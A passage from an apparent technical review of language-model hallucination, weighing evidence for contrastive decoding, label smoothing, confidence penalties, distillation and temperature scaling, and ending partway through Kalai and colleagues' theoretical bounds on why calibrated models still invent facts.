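They tested the method on XSUM, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, using two models, one trained only on XSUM and a pretrained one called BART. For the first model, they searched over settings and chose $\lambda\approx0.13$ and $\tau\approx3.6$. Subtracting the prior at every step lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the human summary, by 3.13%, while subtracting it only at uncertain steps lowered the score by 0.98%.

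The evidence that the method reduces hallucinations is weak. FACTScore, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose from 0.155 to 0.167 for the first model and from 0.126 to 0.128 for BART. FactCC, another such measure, fell from 0.221 to 0.193 for the first model and from 0.232 to 0.227 for BART. Van der Poel and colleagues trust FACTScore more because its checker was trained on XSUM, but they had no human judges. They also rescored 500 human-written summaries in which annotators had marked unsupported passages. In the first model, the average log-probability of unsupported tokens fell by 0.50, but that of supported tokens also fell, by 0.35. The same 500 summaries had helped to choose the settings, which probably makes this result look better than it should. In one of the paper's examples, about a drunk driver who killed a motorcyclist, the first model's corrected output had the driver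 killing "a couple".

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2024) suspected that an article's topic prompts the model to write whatever is typical of it. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information*, they therefore changed what the decoder subtracts, comparing a token's probability given the article with its probability given the topic. They report more faithful summaries on XSUM.

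Shi and colleagues found larger gains. They applied context-aware decoding at every step with $\alpha=0.5$, taking the prior from the same model run without the article. Scores on FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, rose for all eight models they tested. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 76.8 to 87.8 on the CNN-DM news collection and from 47.7 to 66.4 on XSUM.

Some of that gain may be unrelated to the prior. When the prior gives the plausible tokens equal probability, subtracting it doesn't change their order, and the formula reduces to $p(y\mid x,h)^{1+\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.5$, this is equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67. Shi and colleagues generated the summaries by top-p sampling, so context-aware decoding also made the model less likely to draw an improbable token. Comparing it with ordinary sampling at a lower temperature would separate the two effects.

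### Documents that contradict the model's memory

Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding for questions about documents, so sharpening alone can't explain the gains there, because it never changes the top token. In the NQ-Swap test, each question comes with a document in which a random name of the same kind replaces the true answer, and the model should give the replacement. With $\alpha=1$, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. On MemoTrap, where the model must write a proverb with an unusual ending, such as "Better late than early", accuracy rose from 25.8% to 50.6%.

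These tests suit the method because the prior is wrong by design. The answer that NQ-Swap counts as correct is also false, so a higher score means the model is more faithful to the document but less factual. Gains were much smaller for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions. The 11-billion-parameter version already scored 73.0% on NQ-Swap without the method, which raised its score to 77.1% but lowered its accuracy with the original documents from 85.5% to 82.5%. FLAN-T5 had been trained on those original questions, so its prior was probably good for them.

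A search engine may supply unreliable documents. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B the same questions with right, missing, wrong or conflicting facts from a knowledge graph. They compared ordinary decoding with context-aware decoding and with its successor *AdaCAD* (2024), which recalculates the weight at each step. The weight is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much the predictions with and without the document differ.

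In the 267 cases where the model was right without the document and the document was wrong, ordinary decoding gave a wrong answer 19.9% of the time, context-aware decoding 47.9% and *AdaCAD* 69.7%. Each method was right in 11% to 13% of these cases, so the difference came from abstentions, which the subtraction turned into wrong answers. The methods were scored by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the document was right, *AdaCAD* scored highest of the methods tested, with 66.8 against 55.7 for ordinary decoding. Over all four kinds of context, however, ordinary decoding scored 27.5, context-aware decoding 16.3 and *AdaCAD* 15.0.

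An adaptive weight doesn't solve the problem because the divergence is symmetric, so it has the same value whether the document or the model's memory is right. When the document was wrong, *AdaCAD*'s average weight was 0.375 on questions the model could answer without the document and 0.367 on the others, a difference within the margin of error. Pham and Tran conclude that a decoder also needs an estimate of how often documents are right in the setting where it will be used, and separate evidence about how reliable the model's own knowledge is.

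Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, derive the same dilemma from the formula. They write the adjusted distribution as

$$q(y)\propto p(y\mid h)^{1-\tau}\,p(y\mid x,h)^{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is now a weight and not the entropy threshold. A value of 0 ignores the document, 1 is ordinary decoding with the document, and $1+\alpha$ is context-aware decoding. For the right token $a$ and a rival $b$, the log-odds are

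$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)}=(1-\tau)\log\frac{p(a\mid h)}{p(b\mid h)}+\tau\log\frac{p(a\mid x,h)}{p(b\mid x,h)}.$$

If the memory favors the right answer $a$ and a false document favors $b$, the first logarithm is positive and the second is negative. Raising $\tau$ then always shifts the output further toward $b$, and the error grows without limit as $\tau$ increases above 1. Only a value between 0 and 1 can recover $a$, but it also weakens the correction when the document is right.

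Jiang and colleagues therefore decide at each step whether to favor the document. If the top token has a higher probability with the document than without it, their method amplifies the document's influence. Otherwise it mixes the predictions made with and without the document. Across four model families, accuracy rose from below 6% to between 16% and 33% when the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, and it did not fall when the document was right. Because the choice rests on the model's own confidence, the method will still amplify a false document that makes the model very confident.

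Subtracting the prior can cause errors even when the document is correct. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026), which tested models including Llama and Ministral, gives an example in which a model was asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model correctly answered "Michael Gambon" both without a document and with one that stated the fact. With context-aware decoding or *AdaCAD*, it answered "Richard Harris", the first actor. This can happen because a document may add little to the probability of an answer that is already likely, so subtracting the prior can lower that answer's score more than the scores of other answers.

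Tao and Agrawal's own method uses the prediction made without the document when that prediction is confident and matches the one made with the document. Otherwise it uses the prediction made with the document, and it subtracts the prior only if that prediction is uncertain, which happened for 1% to 2% of the tokens. When they replaced the subtraction with ordinary decoding from the document, accuracy changed by at most one point on each of four sets of 100 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, then, nearly all the benefit came from choosing which prediction to use. They could not run any of the subtraction methods on GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's interface does not provide the token scores. Where the scores are available, the methods still need two predictions for every token, which adds computation.

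### Translations

A translation model may behave unpredictably without a source sentence. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding*, instead give it a random sentence $x'$ from the same document collection. A translation detached from its source should be about as probable with the wrong sentence as with the right one. Their decoder looks for the translation with the highest value of

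$$\sum_t\log\bigl(p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)-\lambda\,p(y_t\mid y_{<t},x')\bigr).$$

The method subtracts probabilities inside the logarithm, so with $\lambda=1$ the expression in brackets would be the margin, except that it would use a random source where the margin uses no source. The researchers used $\lambda=0.7$.

The tests covered two multilingual models in 57 translation directions, mostly involving languages with little training data. Hallucinations were roughly counted as the share of translations scoring below 10 on chrF2, which measures character overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. For the model M2M-100, this share fell from 7.3% to 2.4%, and the share of translations stuck in repetition fell from 9.3% to 2.0%. Choosing different random sentences hardly affected average quality.

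The count of very poor translations also includes output in the wrong language. English output where another language was required rose from 260 to 375 of 57,684 translations. A second comparison subtracts the probability each token would have if the model were instructed to translate into English or back into the source language. This reduced English output to 88 cases and the share of very poor translations to 1.2%. Between English and German or French, where M2M-100 already produced almost no such failures, the source comparison lowered average quality slightly, from 61.3 to 60.8 on chrF2.

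### Image descriptions

Models that describe images have language priors about which things occur together. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, showed a model a picture of a black banana and gradually added random noise. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell and the model increasingly favored "yellow" and "green". With noisy images, models also invented more of the objects that often appear with a dining table. Visual contrastive decoding uses the noisy image in place of an input without a source, with $\alpha=1$ and a plausibility cutoff of one tenth.

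The main test, POPE, consists of questions about whether a given object is in an image, and the right answer is "yes" half the time. Subtracting the prior raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 83.3% to 87.7% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only from 79.0% to 80.9% when they were objects that usually occur with those in the image. The method should help most in the second case.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, attribute these gains to side effects. LLaVA-1.5 answered "no" too often on many questions, and a noisy image made it answer "no" even more often. Subtracting the prediction from the noisy image therefore pushed the model towards "yes", whether or not the object was there. With greedy decoding, forcing a "yes" whenever the two answers had similar probabilities raised accuracy on random objects from 87.1% to 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for visual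 contrastive decoding. On objects that usually occur together, the method lowered accuracy with greedy decoding from 83.6% to 81.9%.

The other side effect comes from the plausibility constraint, which removes most improbable answers before the model samples one. Leng and colleagues used sampling, and on one set of questions about objects that usually occur together, the constraint alone raised accuracy from 75.1% to 76.3%. The full method reached 76.4%. In free descriptions with greedy decoding, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

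Subtraction can work with a better comparison input. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that subtraction helps only if the comparison raises the score of a present object more than it raises the score of its absent rival. They checked this on 2,000 images with five-option questions, before applying any plausibility constraint, so that neither side effect could interfere. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one right option.

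| What the decoder compares with | Questions where the comparison favors the right object | Accuracy, $\alpha=1$ | Accuracy, $\alpha=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary decoding) | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| Noisy image (visual contrastive decoding) | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| Misleading instruction (ICD) | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| Least-attended parts of the image (SID) | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
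| Altered internal image representation (AvisC) | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

A higher weight helps when the comparison nearly always favors the correct answer, but hurts when it often favors a wrong one. The choice also doesn't transfer safely between models. For InstructBLIP-13B, the misleading instruction reduced accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%, while AvisC raised it to 39.8%. All four models in this study are several years old.

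### Source neglect as a cause

An advantage of these experiments over the training methods of Miao and colleagues is that the model's parameters stay the same, so an improvement cannot come from new knowledge. If greedy decoding gives a wrong answer and subtracting the prior gives the right one, the document had already affected the prediction but the prior outweighed it. The results on NQ-Swap are good evidence that this happens in models like LLaMA-30B when the prior contradicts the document, but they do not show how often it happens with ordinary documents.

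The translation results come closer to answering that, because Sennrich and colleagues used ordinary sentences and the worst failures fell by two thirds. This fits the finding of Dale and colleagues that a low source share is a good sign that a translation is completely detached from its source. The results are less informative about milder hallucinations, which a threshold on chrF2 would miss.

Failure of the method is harder to interpret because it has several possible causes. If the model ignores the source completely, the two distributions are identical, every ratio is 1, and the subtraction changes nothing. If the model misreads the source, the source has raised the probability of the wrong token, and the subtraction raises it further. A poor stand-in for the prior can also make the method fail. This is the most likely reason that noisy images failed in the tests by Chen and colleagues,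 since AvisC did well with the same model and questions.

Subtraction compares a model's predictions with and without a source, so it cannot be used when a chatbot answers from memory. It cannot, for example, correct a chatbot that wrongly recalls Haruki Murakami as a Nobel laureate. Its success on tasks that supply a source is not evidence that ignoring a source causes such errors.

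## Over-sharp distributions and the attempts to smooth them

The training target may explain why a chatbot makes false statements when it answers from memory and has no source to neglect. Training text contains exactly one next token at each position, and ordinary training gives that token a target probability of 1 and all other tokens 0. Researchers call this a one-hot target or a hard label. Nguyen and colleagues argue that hard labels teach a model to give too little probability to reasonable alternatives, and that the resulting over-sharp distribution leads to hallucination.

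In their example of the student who did well in physics, "maths" and "arts" count as mistakes. They also appeal to the principle of maximum entropy, which recommends the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. Their last objection is that hard labels ignore context. "Country" and "continent" are both plausible after "America is a", and "country" is much more likely than "continent" after "She lives in a", but a hard label for "country" is the same in both cases.

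These objections don't account for the fact that a model learns from many examples. A hard label records only what one writer wrote, but the frequencies across many writers supply the information it lacks. If "continent" follows "America is a" more often than it follows "She lives in a", the training text contains that difference.

### Why probabilities move towards 0 and 1

A network computes a score $z_i$ for every token and converts the scores into probabilities:

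$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let $y_i$ be 1 for the token that came next and 0 for the others. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which Lee, Cheung and Zhang (2022) use in *Adaptive Label Smoothing with Self-Knowledge in Natural Language Generation*, is then

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}=p_i-y_i.$$

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. If the correct token has a probability of 0.9, its gradient is −0.1, so training raises its score. At 0.99 the gradient shrinks to −0.01, and it reaches zero only at a probability of 1, which no finite scores can produce. Repeated training on a single example therefore keeps pushing the correct token's probability towards 1 and all the others towards 0.

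The outcome is different if the same context has several continuations. Suppose "The student did well in" occurs ten times in the training text, followed by "physics" four times, "maths" three times and "arts" three times. When the model gives "physics" a probability of 0.4, each of the four occurrences of "physics" pushes its score up by 0.6, and each of the other six pushes it down by 0.4. The pushes total 2.4 in each direction, so they cancel, and the model settles at the real frequency, having learned the alternatives from hard labels alone.

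Long passages rarely repeat word for word, but a network uses the same parameters for similar contexts, so a similar phrase such as "The pupil did well in" has much the same effect as an exact repeat. Distributions become over-sharp when a network has enough capacity, and is trained on the same examples often enough, to learn each continuation separately. That is harder with abundant and varied text. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes language models as fairly well calibrated after the first stage of training, which uses such text.

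Guo and colleagues observed over-sharpness in a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes. Late in training, the network began to overfit its probabilities and became too confident, and its loss on test images rose. Over the same period, its error rate on those images fell from 29% to 27%, so over-sharpness does not have to come with more errors.

Language models are more prone to this problem during fine-tuning, when developers train them further on a much smaller dataset. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, compared open models before and after instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on example requests and responses. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the tuned models were visibly overconfident, whichever instruction data developers had used. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects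 of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found the same shift in every language it tested.

### Label smoothing

The oldest remedy in wide use mixes the hard label with a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary. For a vocabulary of $K$ tokens and a smoothing rate $\varepsilon$, the new target is

$$\tilde{y}_i=(1-\varepsilon)\,y_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}.$$

A common setting is $\varepsilon=0.1$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the correct token then has a target probability of 0.900002 and each of the others has 0.000002, so the 49,999 wrong tokens together receive almost exactly 10%.

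Under greedy decoding this does no harm, because the correct token is still by far the most probable. Under plain sampling, a model that matched the target exactly would produce an arbitrary token about one time in ten, so only 12% of 20-token sentences would contain none. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 would remove the problem here, since the correct token reaches the threshold alone. A threshold of 0.95 would also admit about 25,000 arbitrary tokens, and the model would pick one of them 5% of the time.

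Real models probably lose less than this. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) cites an English–German translation model whose perplexity rose from 4.67 to 4.92 with smoothing of 0.1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Taking 10% off the probability of every correct token would have raised the perplexity to 5.19.

Label smoothing also does not address the objection that hard labels treat plausible alternatives as no better than implausible ones. After "The student did well in", it gives "maths" and "carrot" the same extra probability.

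Label smoothing does improve calibration. Müller and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.056 for the next-token predictions of an ordinary English–German translation model and 0.019 for one with label smoothing. Smoothing also improved the BLEU score. When they instead corrected the ordinary model's calibration by changing its temperature, BLEU rose only slightly, so better calibration explains only part of the improvement.

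Huang and colleagues applied smoothing of 0.1 while instruction-tuning large language models. These are some of their MMLU results, with accuracy converted to the share of wrong answers.

| Model and instruction data | ECE, hard labels | ECE, smoothed | Wrong answers, hard labels | Wrong answers, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 0.134 | 0.094 | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Tulu 3 | 0.050 | 0.012 | 34.9% | 35.4% |
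| Gemma-2-2B, Tulu 3 | 0.341 | 0.020 | 46.7% | 46.9% |

Gemma's calibration error fell almost to zero, but the model still got nearly half the questions wrong. Across all nine model-data combinations and three question sets, accuracy changed by at most 1.1 percentage points.

The calibration benefit was much weaker in the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how sharp a small model's distribution can be. The lowest entropy the distribution can reach grows with the size of the vocabulary and shrinks rapidly with the length of the internal vector from which the model computes its scores. So a small model with a large vocabulary may be unable to become overconfident, and smoothing cannot correct underconfidence. They explain the large effect in Gemma-2-2B by a cap on its scores, which by their analysis lets a small model become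 overconfident.

None of these experiments measured hallucination in free text. Wang and Sennrich came closest to a direct test. Their translation models hallucinated on unfamiliar subjects at a rate of 33% with label smoothing and 35% without it. If over-sharp distributions were the main cause of hallucination, smoothing should have made a larger difference.

### Penalizing confidence

A second method leaves the hard label alone and adds a cost for low entropy. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues, in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, use the loss

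$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(y\mid x)-\beta H(p),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the entropy with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(-\log p_i-H).$$

For a high-probability top token, $-\log p_i$ is smaller than the average $H$, so this gradient is negative and the penalty lowers the token's score.

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are closely related. Kullback–Leibler divergence, written $D$, measures how far one distribution is from another. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) writes label smoothing as ordinary cross-entropy plus a multiple of $D(u\,\|\,p)$, where $u$ is the uniform distribution and $p$ is the model's predicted distribution. The confidence penalty uses $D(p\,\|\,u)$ instead. The order matters because $D(u\,\|\,p)$ becomes infinite if any token's probability falls to zero,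 so label smoothing requires the model to give every token some probability, however absurd the token. The confidence penalty doesn't require this, because $D(p\,\|\,u)$ can never exceed $\log K$, where $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

A strong penalty can still spread probability over absurd tokens. If only one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 can come next, the loss with $\beta=0.05$ is lowest when the other tokens together get about 0.01% of the probability. With $\beta=0.1$ they get 19%, more than under label smoothing.

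On a standard language-modelling test, the penalty lowered perplexity from 78.4 to 74.7, while label smoothing lowered it to 76.6. In English–German translation, either method raised BLEU by more than a point if the model had no other protection against overfitting. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, the gain was at most about 0.1. Since the hard labels were the same with and without dropout, the smaller gain fits the view that the harm comes from overfitting a limited dataset.

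### Adaptive smoothing

Fixed smoothing treats a nearly certain prediction and an undecided one alike. Lee and colleagues set the rate separately for each prediction, from the entropy of the model's own distribution:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log K}$$

A model that puts everything on one token gets $\alpha=1$, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary gets 0. They also replace the uniform distribution with the predictions $p^{\text{old}}$ of an earlier version of the same model, chosen because it translated a separate set of sentences best:

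$$\tilde{y}_i=(1-\alpha)\,y_i+\alpha\,p_i^{\text{old}}$$

This avoids the "carrot" problem, since the earlier version has learned which alternatives are plausible. If it also gave "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", the target remains sharp.

The rate $\alpha$ is high almost everywhere. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it is 0.97 when a prediction is split 90% to 10% between two tokens, and 0.79 when it is split evenly among ten, so most of the target comes from the earlier model rather than the training text.

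On three translation tasks, this method raised BLEU by 1.4 to 3.8 points over ordinary training, while uniform smoothing raised it by 0.6 to 1.9. Lee and colleagues also report better calibration, but a higher BLEU score is poor evidence that a model hallucinates less.

### Soft labels from a teacher

In knowledge distillation, a model called the student learns to reproduce the next-token distribution of another model, the teacher. These distributions are soft labels. Nguyen and colleagues added them to the ordinary loss with a weight $\lambda$:

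$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_i y_i\log p_i^{\text{student}}-\lambda\sum_i p_i^{\text{teacher}}\log p_i^{\text{student}}$$

This is equivalent to training on a single mixed target, $(y_i+\lambda p_i^{\text{teacher}})/(1+\lambda)$. If the training text has "physics" and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.4, the target for "physics" is 0.994 at $\lambda=0.01$, 0.7 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.45 at $\lambda=10$.

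They used three student–teacher pairs: Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion. They fine-tuned each teacher on Dolly, a collection of instructions and responses, and then trained the student on the same collection with the teacher's soft labels. The Llama-2 student also learned from responses its teacher had written. For comparison, they fine-tuned each student on Dolly with hard labels only.

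The students then summarized news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSUM, neither of which was used in fine-tuning. Of the automatic measures, factual consistency uses a classifier to judge whether the article supports the summary, and factual rate estimates whether a passage is factual from how much the model attends to the article and to its own text. Each cell below gives the score with hard labels, then with the largest distillation weight in the published results (10 for Llama-2 and 1 for the others).

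| Student | Consistency, CNN/Daily Mail | Consistency, XSUM | Factual rate, CNN/Daily Mail | Factual rate, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 86.3 → 87.7 | 73.8 → 76.2 | 94.8 → 93.9 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5 → 93.8 | 79.2 → 80.9 | 80.7 → 78.0 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 92.3 → 92.5 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 89.5 → 90.2 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

Factual consistency rose in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, while factual rate rose in three and fell in three. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs with different settings. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the human summaries, also changed in both directions. It rose from 28.0 to 28.8 for Llama-2 on CNN/Daily Mail but fell from 20.6 to 20.2 for Llama-3.1 on XSUM.

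Nguyen and colleagues, who used no human judges, conclude that distillation reduces hallucination in most cases. But they describe factual rate as the measure designed specifically for detecting hallucination, so its three declines are hard to dismiss.

Their main example concerns the rugby player Josh Strauss. The Qwen student trained on hard labels wrote a history of his new club, Sale Sharks, instead of summarizing the article. The distilled student summarized the article closely but added that he had signed a "two-year contract". Nguyen and colleagues call this a minor refinement, but the article as they print it doesn't give the contract's length, so the addition is a small hallucination by the usual definition in summarization.

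They also tested much smaller students, with 350 million to 1 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. Most scores for overlap with the reference answers rose, though OPT-350M scored lower on all four measures for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Overlap is a poor measure of truth, since a false answer can share most of its words with a true one.

### Softness or the teacher's knowledge

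Even where distillation helped, the reason is uncertain. Soft labels may have made the student less confident, or the larger teacher may have passed on what it knew about facts and about staying close to a source. A study could separate these explanations by also training some students with label smoothing, which softens the target without adding knowledge, and others on the teacher's answers as hard labels. Nguyen and colleagues did neither. In the Llama-2 pair, the text written by the teacher may also have helped.

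They also did not measure the confidence of the distilled students, so their summarization experiments do not test whether soft labels reduce overconfidence. They did measure the confidence of four other models after ordinary fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.4%, and its confidence in its remaining wrong answers also rose. Part of the change may come from the test format, because the original model's prompt included worked examples and the tuned model's did not. Still, if overconfidence caused the wrong answers, one would not expect fewer of them as overconfidence increased.

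An image classification experiment by Müller and colleagues comes closer to separating the two explanations. It compared student models whose training targets gave the same total probability to wrong classes. At every level of that probability, students trained on an ordinary teacher's outputs were more accurate than students trained with label smoothing, so accuracy also depended on how the teacher distributed probability among the wrong classes.

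Results from teachers trained with label smoothing support the same conclusion. On handwritten digits, a teacher trained with smoothing had an error rate of 0.59%, compared with 0.67% for a teacher trained without it. But the smoothed teacher's student did worse, with an error rate of 0.91% compared with 0.74% for the other teacher's student. Smoothing had erased much of the information about which wrong answers resembled the right one, which left the student much less to learn from.

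Lee and colleagues' results complicate this, because an earlier version of the same model was a useful teacher despite having no extra training data. A teacher seems to help when its probabilities distinguish good alternatives from bad ones, and it does not need to be larger or know more facts. These studies measured accuracy and translation quality, so it is unclear whether the same holds for hallucination.

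### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling can correct over-sharpness after training is finished. Dividing every score by the temperature $T$ amounts to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling:

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

To calibrate a model, researchers choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on examples held back from training. Mattei and Loureiro show that at this $T$ the average loss implied by the model's own probabilities equals its actual average loss.

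In this invented example, a model has to name the capital of Australia and wrongly prefers Sydney.

| Answer | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Canberra | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Raising positive numbers to the same positive power doesn't change their order, so greedy decoding gives "Sydney" at every temperature. If the model's top answers to questions like this one are right 47% of the time, $T=2$ calibrates the model's confidence in them perfectly but doesn't correct the wrong ones. Sampling at $T=2$ raises the chance of "Canberra" only from 30% to 33%, and it nearly doubles the chance of "Melbourne". When the top answer is right, the same change would produce more false answers.

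The flaw is hard to avoid with simple methods. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among methods that compute new scores as weighted sums of the old ones plus constants, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the top prediction. Any other such method can correct a wrong top token but can also displace a right one. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) proposes choosing a separate temperature for each input, but this doesn't change the order of the answers to any one input.

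Beam search is an exception, because it compares partial texts rather than single tokens. Changing the temperature affects each step differently, depending on how the probability is spread there, so a different text can score highest. This is how temperature could slightly improve BLEU in the translation experiment by Müller and colleagues. In sampling, a higher temperature doesn't always raise the entropy of the whole text. Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token language model in which raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 slightly lowers it, because at the lower temperature the model more often chooses the first token that leaves the second uncertain.

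Calibration can reduce false statements if the system is allowed to abstain. A chatbot that answers only when its confidence is above 50% would answer "Sydney" at $T=1$ but abstain at $T=2$, avoiding the false answer without producing the correct one.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Abstention works well only if wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones, and label smoothing can damage this ranking while it improves calibration. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 99% confidence, of which 48 are right, and 50 with 80% confidence, of which 30 are right. Its calibration error is 0.115. If smoothing gave all 100 answers a confidence of 78%, the error would be zero. But a system that could answer only 50 of the questions would then have to choose them at random and would make about 11 mistakes, instead of the 2 it would make by choosing the most confident answers before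 smoothing.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found a milder form of this effect in several kinds of image network. They explain it by comparing the gradients with and without smoothing. For the highest score, $z_{\max}$, the difference is

$$\frac{\partial(\mathcal{L}_{\text{smoothed}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}})}{\partial z_{\max}}=\varepsilon\,(1-P_{\text{error}})-\frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

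where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the probability that the top prediction is wrong. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, smoothing pushes the score down by 0.095 if the prediction is 95% likely to be right, but only by 0.040 if it is 40% likely. It therefore suppresses good predictions more than bad ones.

One test combined ordinary photographs with sketches of the same kinds of object and accepted only the 10% of predictions with the highest confidence. The network had not been trained on sketches. With hard labels, 1.8% of the accepted predictions were wrong. Smoothing of 0.1 raised this to 5.2%, and smoothing of 0.3 to 10.0%, even though smoothing improved accuracy over all the images. Most of the additional errors were on sketches. A chatbot faces a similar situation with questions that its training data hardly covered.

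There is little evidence for text. Xia and colleagues trained small networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using much heavier smoothing of 0.6. The smoothed network made fewer errors overall but more among its most confident predictions. For large language models, Huang and colleagues report accuracy and several measures of calibration error, but not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Their smoothed models may therefore be better or worse at abstaining when they would otherwise answer wrongly.

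The damage from label smoothing is partly reversible. Xia and colleagues found that image networks trained with it had higher top scores on wrong predictions than on right ones given the same probability. Dividing each prediction's scores by their overall size, and using the largest result as the confidence, therefore ranks the errors lower. This brought the smoothed networks' rankings close to those of networks trained with hard labels, and made little difference when applied to the hard-label networks themselves.

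## Why a well-calibrated model still makes things up

Label smoothing almost eliminated the calibration error of one language model but left nearly half of its answers wrong. There is a theoretical reason to expect such results. Training text leaves out many facts that nobody could infer from the rest, and a model that imitates the text well will make statements about such facts anyway. Most of these statements will be false even if the model is not overconfident. This is the main challenge to the claim that overconfidence causes hallucination.

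### Facts that follow no pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model can learn the rule behind 572 < 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen, but it can't use a rule to work out what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A model that predicts text well should assign a reasonable probability to a sentence saying that a woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant because the reviews were good. If the model generates text from the same probabilities, nearly every sentence of this kind will be false, because plausible lunches that nobody ate far outnumber the real ones.

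Birthdays are arbitrary in the same way. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how much is missing from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Removing a random example from the training set removes its fact entirely only if that fact appeared once. The singleton rate is therefore the chance that a random example would be new to a model trained on all the others. In a large dataset, it is also roughly the chance that the next example from the same source will be new. The model may have memorized every fact that appears once, so these facts need not cause errors themselves, but their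 number indicates how many other facts the model has never seen.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \text{singleton rate}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents. A model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it generates with a given probability each make up, on average, that same share of real text. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, and that the model writes without a prompt (a question or other text to respond to). It also assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true.

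### Generating is at least as hard as judging

In a 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues derived a more general result by comparing the tasks of writing valid statements and recognizing them. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. Training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors, and the model learns a distribution $\hat p$.

A judge has to sort a mixture of statements, half of them from the training distribution and half picked at random from the errors. Any language model can do this job by accepting a statement if $\hat p$ gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ and rejecting it otherwise. The model's error rate as a writer is then tied to its error rate as a judge:

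$$\text{err}\ \ge\ 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

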